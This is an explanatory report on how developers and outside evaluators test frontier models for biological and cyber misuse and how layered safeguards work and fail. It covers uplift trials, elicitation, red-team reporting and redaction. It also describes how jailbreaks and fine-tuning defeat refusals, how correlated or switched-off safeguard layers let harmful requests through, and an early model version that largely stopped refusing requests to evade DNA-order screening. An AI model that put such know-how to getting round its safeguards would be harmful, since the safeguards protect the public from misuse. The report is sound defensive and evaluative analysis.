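Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a larger exercise that tested the model in two scenarios with 16 participants each. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

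At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or seven and a half times the 16 hours that participants had. The 15 days is the graders' estimate, and nobody tested it by trying to reproduce the reports. It may also reflect how much text and analysis the model can produce rather than how useful the material is. Saving 13 days on a plan that will fail helps an attacker little, so the low feasibility scores are the more reassuring result, although graders may have marked down ambitious proposals that a good laboratory might make work.

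Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because none of them tried without it and people may underestimate what they could do with a search engine and two days of hard work.

The experts' comments are more informative than the scores. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 found errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model overstated how well its plans would work, but revised them readily when challenged. Users who knew enough to object caught the errors, while others left them in their work. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the model cited loosely relevant research and overstated the value of small variations on existing work. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Turner, two leading experts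 in pandemic science gave a version without safeguards short, open-ended prompts, as a beginner looking for ideas might. They found that it had difficulty combining known concepts into new threats.

Developers combine such findings with their test scores to reach an overall judgement. In June, for instance, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the company's next threshold for biological risk, but he doubts that exercises like these will give advance warning when somebody learns to work around the models' weaknesses.

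### Controlled uplift trials

A controlled trial measures uplift by comparing how two randomly assigned groups perform on the same task. The control group can use the internet and other ordinary tools, and the other group also gets the model. If the groups are large enough, differences in talent and effort should roughly cancel out, and any remaining gap in performance is probably due to the model. None of the exercises with experts had a control group of this kind.

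Participants normally use a model with its safeguards turned off, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Graders score the work using a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, ideally without knowing which group produced it.

Early trials found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study in which teams spent seven weeks planning such an attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model too. Experts found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of plans. OpenAI ran a trial that month with 50 biologists and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested models far weaker than today's, so they are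 useful mainly as a historical baseline.

By 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. As it reported in its system card for the Claude 4 models that May, the control group scored an average of 25% on the rubric, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. There are two ways to express the gap:

difference = 63% − 25% = 38 percentage points

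ratio = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic used the ratio, which it reported as 2.53 for Opus 4, based on unrounded scores. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70, which implies a score of just over 42%. Opus 4 was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for the trial, but the company considered the result too close to rule out serious help and released the model with stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic still applied its lighter safeguards to Sonnet 4.

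The ratio is very sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of exactly 2.8. One or two weaker participants in a small control group could have made that difference. Even with perfect plans, the ratio cannot exceed 4 when the control group scores 25%, or 2.5 when it scores 40%. A trial with well-informed participants could therefore never reach a fixed threshold of 2.8.

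Another problem with scoring a plan by adding up points is that in a real attempt the chances of success at each step multiply. If ten steps carry equal weight, a plan that earns full marks on nine and zero on the last scores 90% but has no chance of working. The graders in Anthropic's trial found critical failures in every plan, including those written with Opus 4. The model clearly helped people write better plans, but the trial could not show whether it brought any of them closer to a weapon, because improving a plan from hopeless to nearly workable changes its chance of success very little.

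In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of what 153 novices could do in a laboratory, published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with models (about four people) and 6.6% of the group without (about five).

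There were too few successes to show much either way. The individual tasks provide more data, and the group with models did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but even that gap was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to an uplift as large as the one in Anthropic's planning trial.

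*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial by researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio that covered only work people can do at a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

Across these trials, the measured improvement from using a model was about fourfold for answering questions, 2.5-fold for writing a plan and perhaps 1.4-fold for laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the trials used different people, models and measures, but it fits the idea that models help most with the parts of the job that consist of information. Models have improved a good deal since the summer of 2025, so a null result from that time is weak evidence about Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

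### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. For example, a biologist may know by sight that a dish of cells is unhealthy. If making a biological weapon depends on such skill, a novice with perfect instructions will still fail, and a model that only provides instructions adds little risk. If the skill matters less than experts think, high scores on the VCT and in planning trials are much more alarming.

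The case that tacit knowledge matters draws on the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that programmes struggled even with money, materials and trained scientists, because the necessary skills belonged to particular people and teams and did not transfer easily. On this view, a novice working alone is in a far worse position than the governments whose programmes failed.

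Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, reject this reasoning and argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also point to past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they identify what a person needs to know to complete a technical project, and argue that language models can put that knowledge into words. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from manufactured DNA. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

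The bomb-maker is a good counterexample to the claim that amateurs can never do difficult technical work. He is weaker evidence about biology, because living material can die or change without any visible sign and because one success does not show how many others tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey also assessed the guidance themselves rather than testing it with novices.

The best reply comes from the Active Site trial, which did roughly that. Its participants had written protocols and videos from the internet, and half of them could also ask AI models questions at any hour. About 94% still failed to complete the core tasks, so accurate guidance was not enough for most novices. The tasks were only part of what an attacker would have to do, and participants did not have to hide their work from the police.

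The same trial also gives some support to Brent and McKelvey. About nine people completed the core tasks in a single summer, five of them without using a model. So some beginners can overcome the barrier of tacit knowledge with ordinary sources and practice. An attacker might be more determined than a study volunteer and could spend years trying. If many people tried, a success rate of a few per cent might be enough.

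Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Brent and McKelvey mostly ask whether a novice can learn the necessary skills from words, and the trial suggests that a few can. A developer assessing uplift needs to know whether a model teaches those skills better than the internet does, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. It may be that novices can learn the skills and models add little. The absolute risk would then be higher than many experts think, but the uplift would be small.

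Newer models could change the answer to the second question. A model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a textbook cannot do, and the VCT measures something close to that ability. However, Anthropic's experts found that people without specialist knowledge tend to carry a model's mistakes forward. Repeating the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 and enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate would be far more informative than another set of questions.

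### Elicitation

All these tests can underestimate what a model can do. Testers use "elicitation" to mean trying to get a model's best performance. Success on a test shows that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. This matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it failed.

Refusals are the most obvious source of error. On SecureBio's screening test, an updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra with only its external classifiers removed refused every request, so a tester with access only to that version would have learned nothing about what the model could do. Removing the safeguards may not completely solve the problem. Anthropic found that its safeguards-off version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it did not think this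 affected its conclusions. Anthropic used this version for several of the biology tests, and it was also an earlier snapshot than the released model.

Persistence matters as well. On ExploitBench, prompting Mythos 5.1 to continue when it stopped early raised its average from 11.80 stages to 12.61, a gain of about 7% for almost no effort. A real attacker could also start again many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

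1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts on the same problem rarely are, since a model that analyzes a flaw incorrectly once will often do so again, so the true chance would usually be lower. Even so, a tester who reports only the average success rate may seriously understate what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

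How participants use a model can also limit their results in a trial. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were either not using the models well or overruling correct answers. Partly for this reason, Anthropic gave the biologists in its Mythos 5.1 exercise specialist partners. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams still reported practical problems with the tools, some of them unrelated to the model's ability. Better tools and more experienced users could raise the results without any change to the model.

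Testers can also overestimate the risk. If the misuse case assumes a beginner working alone, a score that took a team of specialists several weeks to obtain will overstate what he could do at first, although he may later be able to use their techniques if someone publishes them. Repeated attempts help more in some fields than in others. Someone attacking software can run each exploit and keep the one that works, but a novice with ten plans for a biological weapon usually cannot tell which is sound, and testing each one could take months of laboratory work.

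## What red-team reports record and leave out

Elicitation can change a model's score, so readers need to know how the testers obtained it. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in its plans for a working group on biological evaluations that a result describes how a specified AI system performed under a specified procedure. Many reports leave out some details of the system or procedure, sometimes because the testers were in a hurry and sometimes because the details would help an attacker.

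### The parts of a report

A report should first identify the exact version of the model tested, because developers save many versions during training and may test one and release another. It should also list which safeguards were on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that a developer who reports only on the protected version can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. Readers can also overestimate the danger to the public if they don't know that safeguards were off. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range, but according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had turned the cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary subscriber should not expect the same help.

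A red-team report can also record what access the testers had and when. For its report on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with biological filtering off throughout. From this, a reader can tell that the testers had only a week and that the results don't show how well the filters work.

Testers' opinions deserve much more weight when the testers know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned the model by hand. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement.

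Small changes to a task can alter the result. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggested no progress in virology. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single answer to each question, before SecureBio had published its recommended method. SecureBio later tested both models on its harder all-or-nothing format, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

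The number and origin of the questions matter too. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but the sample is small.

Without a baseline, a reader cannot tell whether a score is high. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in chemistry and biology only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had answered a harder format of the virology test than Gemini had.

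A careful report also gives the number of runs and the likely error, and separates the results from the testers' judgement about them. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether they decided this in advance, and whether there were any notable disagreements. The authors should also say what kind of material they have withheld.

### SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra

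SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its interim findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The interim findings gave OpenAI time to change the model and SecureBio time to test the change. If SecureBio had waited for its final report, the two organizations would have had four days before the release to do both. SecureBio published its own summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

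OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. SecureBio compared versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. The version with safeguards off shows what an attacker could get if every protection failed. Another version kept the model's trained refusals but had no biological classifiers, so it shows what the model would refuse on its own. The production versions had both the refusals and the classifiers, and show what an ordinary user would encounter.

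The most important finding was a drop in refusals on SecureBio's screening test, in which testers ask an agent to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every such request even without classifiers. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused 2.1% of them.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's own refusals | Classifiers | Requests refused |
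|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards-off | Off | Off | 0% |
| Early version without classifiers | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version without classifiers | On | Off | 100% |
| Production versions | On | On | 100% |

OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem. The production versions refused every request throughout, so a team that tested only those would have recorded a 100% refusal rate both before and after the change. The classifiers were blocking the requests, which hid that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared on this task.

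The second layer matters when the first one fails. If the classifiers block a share c of harmful requests, and the model refuses a share r of those that get past them, the share that the model answers is

(1 − c) × (1 − r)

A jailbreak might get 50 of every 1,000 requests past the classifiers (an invented figure). At the rates SecureBio measured, the early version of the model would answer 49 of those 50, and the updated version would answer none. The result for the updated version is optimistic, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also get past the model's own refusals. SecureBio also points out that a developer may turn classifiers off for customers with trusted access, in which case protection depends more on the model's own refusals.

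In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and carried on helping. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk but warned that a user might apply the same help to something harmful. A refusal rate counts that response the same as full cooperation, so testers have to read the answers too.

The updated version's perfect score also covers only one task. OpenAI knew which test the model had failed and could have corrected that behaviour without improving similar behaviours. To guard against this, SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests, according to its published principles, and keeps some tasks private to check whether models do worse on them. It also ran a broader refusal test, BioTIER, on GPT-6.2 Astra.

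### An outside review of Anthropic's findings

Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside test of the biological abilities of Mythos 5.1, but outside reviewers examined its published evidence in September 2026. They considered whether the model could replace the very specialised experts that a well-funded team would need to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had concluded that it could not, and the reviewers agreed that it was unlikely to be able to. Replacing those experts is a higher threshold than significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, which Anthropic already assumed the model could do.

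The reviewers thought the evidence was thin. Much of it came from exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts. They also wanted new automated tests, because expert exercises are slow and may not keep up with the models. As far as they knew, Anthropic had not introduced any automated tests for this threshold since May.

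They also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too few resources on one automated test of RNA sequence design. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

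This comparison is rough, because the cost of a scientist's time does not show whether the model would do better with a larger budget. The reviewers also suggested, more usefully, that Anthropic publish how the score changes as the budget grows. The budget was probably adequate if the score hardly changes, but Anthropic stopped too soon if it keeps rising.

The reviewers' most serious objection was the lack of an outside check. For some other risks, such as a model acting on its own, Anthropic had given third parties a version close to the final one. It disclosed nothing similar for chemical and biological risks, where the conclusion depended heavily on a few people's judgement. At a minimum, they wanted an outsider to see all the unpublished evidence, ask questions and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

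The reviewers' agreement is only modest support for Anthropic because they worked from public evidence. They could check its reasoning but not its observations, and they could not notice a missing result. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), third-party assessments can confirm a developer's claims and add independent methods and expertise. The reviewers mainly contributed expertise. SecureBio found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra by running versions that the public never had, and nobody could have found them by reading a system card.

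### Reporting standards

The STREAM standard sets out what developers should report about chemical and biological tests, and the AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, performance, baselines and the interpretation of the results. A report can earn full or partial credit for each criterion. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test clearly.

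Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the companies had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Some criteria are alternatives, which left 23 to count. At least one report met 16 of them in full or in part, but no developer's account of a single test met nearly that many. The fullest in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the fullest in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation or a concrete account of what would have changed the developer's conclusion.

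Some recent reports record more. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could criticise its token budget only because Anthropic had disclosed it. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives the versions, the dates and the experts' scores. But readers often still cannot tell what result would have worried the developer, as with OpenAI's simulated laboratory.

The first version of STREAM scores benchmarks, such as question sets, but not red-team exercises or uplift trials. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on exercises with experts. A developer in that position could meet every STREAM criterion for its benchmarks and still tell readers very little about the evidence behind its decision.

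AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. SecureBio belongs to the Forum and helped develop the standard. As SecureBio applies it, evaluators disclose their funding and other conflicts of interest, and never accept payment that depends on the results. They choose their own methods, write their own conclusions, and tell the reader if their access was inadequate. In its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reviews its own work against the standard.

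In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for these evaluators to have the same access as senior staff doing comparable assessments, and funding that would continue even if their findings were unflattering. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms but concedes that far more work is needed.

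Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses serious conflicts of interest. On its checklist, evaluators report whether their staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who has just left the developer, or has a job offer from it, can answer no. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which the evaluators answered no although one of them was discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's worry about losing access to future models.

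The criticism about recent and future jobs is convincing, and the Forum could easily fix this by adding a question about them. AEF-1 already has a general rule that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, but they are more likely to overlook one if no question prompts them. The worry about access is harder to resolve, because OpenAI decides whether SecureBio can test its next model before release. SecureBio did publish an unfavourable finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI had already fixed the fault, so publication probably did OpenAI little harm.

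### Redaction

Evaluators have good reason to keep some details secret. A transcript in which an expert gets weapons ideas from an unprotected model could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust whoever summarised it, and companies in other industries have abused that trust. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

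Readers may learn little from a red-team report about what the testers found. In one OpenAI exercise, two pandemic experts asked GPT-6.2 Astra for ideas for new biological threats. They worked in a secure environment, and nobody shared the details beyond the testing group. According to the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI feared that specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas, so it published only the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at this task.

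The secrecy was reasonable, since even a list of mostly bad ideas might contain a dangerous one. However, the verdict was reassuring, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell the product, chose which sentences of the experts' internal report to quote. Developers could make such exercises easier to judge without revealing the ideas by publishing how many hours the experts spent, how they rated the model's answers and whether they approved the public summary.

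Partial redaction often works well. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen. OpenAI did something similar in 2024. Publishing a single question would also do little to help future models memorise the test.

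Who decides what to remove also matters. SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but developers may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio itself withholds dangerous material and tells readers whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would let companies redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A deadline would stop a company from delaying an unwelcome report indefinitely. The intellectual property exception is easier to abuse, because a developer could call almost any detail of its elicitation commercially valuable.

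*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. This is more practical for software than for biology. Once a vendor has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, testers can usually publish how a model exploited it. Nobody can fix a biological weakness in the same way, so some details may have to stay secret for decades.

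McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers still could not check the evidence themselves, but they would no longer depend on the developer alone. The statement's value would depend on what the third party saw and how long it had to examine it, so it should include both.

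## Safeguards and the steps they block

Capability tests and red-team reports show a developer which steps of a misuse case its model would make easier. The developer then has to make those steps harder again, and how much it can do depends mainly on whether it hosts the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests over the internet and don't get a copy of the model, so the developer can inspect, block or record both the requests and the model's responses.

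Suppose an unskilled attacker wants to break into a small firm's network. He has read that the firm's email server has a known flaw, and he wants a hosted model to write a program that exploits it. A consultant the firm hired to test its defences might send an identical request.

### The layers a request meets

Long before the man thought of his plan, the developer could have removed dangerous material from the training data. Developers find such material with keyword lists or with classifiers that pick out risky documents. The main drawback is that the model also gets worse at legitimate work on the same subject. Removal would do little to stop this man, because exploiting software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. In any field, users can also paste the missing material into the conversation. Researchers have tried to remove knowledge of a subject from trained models,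 but according to the Frontier Model Forum, a little further training may restore it.

The man next has to open an account. An identity check might put him off, but it takes up honest users' time and reduces their privacy, and he may have a false or borrowed identity. Checking everybody is also hard. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every user because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Developers therefore save their strictest checks for customers who want fewer restrictions or a specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, describes a biology model available only to trusted organisations such as research institutes and government partners.

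When the man sends his request, an input classifier reads it before the model answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its classifiers. Staff wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly acceptable, and those that could be legitimate but also matter to the misuse case. They used it to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models on these examples to tell harmful exchanges from permitted ones. Anthropic can revise the constitution and retrain the classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company did this for biology in August 2026, spelling out harmless uses in more detail.

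Classifiers use computing power on every request, though Anthropic described the extra load as moderate. They also produce false positives, some of them intentional. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block certain requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls this band a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then reach only material inside the margin, though a more powerful one can still reach the harmful material beyond it.

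If the man rewords his request and gets it past the classifier, the model itself may refuse. Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of good answers and by rewarding the answers that people or other AI models rate higher. Refusals need no second model, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running the service. However, this training changes the model's responses without removing the underlying information. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that many widely known universal jailbreaks could defeat the refusals of most current models unless classifiers also protected the models. Further training can also undo refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. When customers train their own versions of a Claude model, Anthropic filters their data for harmful content and tests whether the refusals have weakened.

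An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway through. This catches harmless-looking requests that lead to a dangerous answer. It is less useful when the answer also looks harmless, as a short piece of ordinary code might.

A developer also has to decide what the user sees when a classifier blocks a request. With Fable 5, Anthropic replaced many refusals with a fallback: a weaker model answers, and the user is notified. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, that version is allowed to look for flaws in source code, but requests to write exploits are sent to an Opus model. Both the man and the consultant would therefore get a response from an Opus model, subject to that model's own safeguards.

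An answer from a weaker model is better for the consultant than a refusal, but the developer can safely give one only if that model adds little to what an attacker can already do. It is not obvious that this holds in cybersecurity, because the misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in Anthropic's threat intelligence report (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, the less capable part of the company's range.

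If the man gets his program, reviewers may still catch him later by checking the logs. They can use slower but better classifiers than those that run in real time. They can also look at many requests together, since a question about one server may seem harmless until it appears beside forty similar ones. The developer can then close his account. This takes little effort, but he keeps what he has already received and may open another account the next day. Log review also reduces users' privacy somewhat.

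Anthropic has changed its mind about log review more than once. In 2025 it planned to use log review to find new jailbreaks and measure how often its classifiers made mistakes. By February 2026 it had scaled this work back for biological and chemical misuse, and the only reason it gave was that it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". One difficulty may be that a reviewer who finds a suspicious conversation about biology often cannot tell what the person intends, and by then the model has already answered.

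In June, Anthropic began to keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Logs help here because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time would miss such attacks. In September, Anthropic announced a system that would let business customers keep the data on cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic had no stored conversations from them to review.

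### Keeping the layers working

A classifier that blocks attacks now may fail later as attackers learn more about it, so developers pay people to find weaknesses first. Anthropic runs a bug bounty for its biological classifiers through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a model, which they may attack using only eight harmful biology questions. An automated grader scores how informative the answers are. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller sums for narrower ones, to encourage people to report partial successes. From May 2025 to February 2026, the programme averaged more than 100 active participants a month, and Anthropic can use their attempts to train its defences.

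Someone who could sell a jailbreak for $100,000 would have a financial reason not to report it for the bounty, and Anthropic acknowledges that the programme may work less well if jailbreaks are worth more than it pays. Partly for this reason, the company hires threat intelligence firms to search public forums and hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks that people are sharing or selling. The firms also look for leaked API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account, because a thief could avoid the classifiers by using a key from a customer with an exemption. By February the firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but Anthropic said it could not tell whether there were none or whether the firms had failed to reach the places where people trade them.

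After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to repair the weakness without blocking too much else. Anthropic can have a language model write many variations on the attack and then train a classifier to recognise them. In its research, this worked well against similar attacks and less well against different ones. Anthropic expected repairs to take days or weeks. In February 2026 it reported that it had fixed all known jailbreaks except the most recent, and that the repairs had taken longer than it had hoped.

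Repairing a safeguard can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government imposed its export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, so it had an interest in downplaying the problem. But if its tests were right, the new classifier inconvenienced programmers and did little to hinder attackers, because other models could do the same thing.

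Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The proposed score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find the technique. The June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

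All these measures work only if attackers have to go through the developer. Someone who stole the model's weights (its parameters) could run it without classifiers and train away its refusals. Anthropic's protections against theft include requiring two people to authorise certain actions, controlling which software staff computers can run, and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The speed limits help because the files are large. If a model took up one terabyte and a thief could copy only 100 kilobytes a second without raising an alarm, the theft would take almost four months. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed groups from that claim.

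A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and according to Anthropic it often involves thousands of fake accounts. The copy may have none of the original's safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect these attempts too, and has made it harder for new accounts to extract the model's reasoning.

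### When layers fail together

Developers call the use of several layers of safeguards "defence in depth". An extra layer adds less protection when it fails on the same requests as the others.

Suppose a model's refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and its classifier misses 5%. If the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 5 requests in 1,000. But a request that looks innocent to the model may look innocent to the classifier as well. Suppose the classifier misses 40% of the requests that the model has failed to refuse. The share is then

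0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04

or 40 in 1,000, eight times as many. The classifier can still have an overall miss rate of 5% if it misses very few of the requests that the model would have refused anyway. A developer who measured each layer separately would get the same two figures in both cases and could easily underestimate the danger.

Layers can also share a switch. Suppose the refusals and the classifier fail independently when they are on, but a configuration error turns off both for 1% of traffic. The share of harmful requests that gets through is

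0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.015

or about 15 in 1,000. Making both layers perfect would reduce this only to 10 in 1,000, so the developer would do better to look for the error.

Anthropic hires contractors through outside firms to talk to its models and rate the answers, which it uses in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, which should have revealed the fault. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside firms' identity checks could not have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training.

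Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors and other users of these platforms had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-team exercises. Staff read those 62 and a sample from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although Sonnet 5 may have missed the same disguised requests that a classifier would. Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were too short to help an attacker much. That argument relies on its uncertain estimate that an attacker would need weeks or months of help.

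The episode is more worrying as a sign that other faults may exist. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's, to check that the classifiers block the same things on all three. These tests can find faults only on the platforms they cover, and Anthropic's February risk report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In August the company said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

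### Measures outside the model

Some of the best independent safeguards are run by organizations other than the model's developer, such as banks and DNA manufacturers. Their checks do not rely on the developer's classifier, so a jailbreak does not affect them. They also work against attackers who use another developer's model or no model at all.

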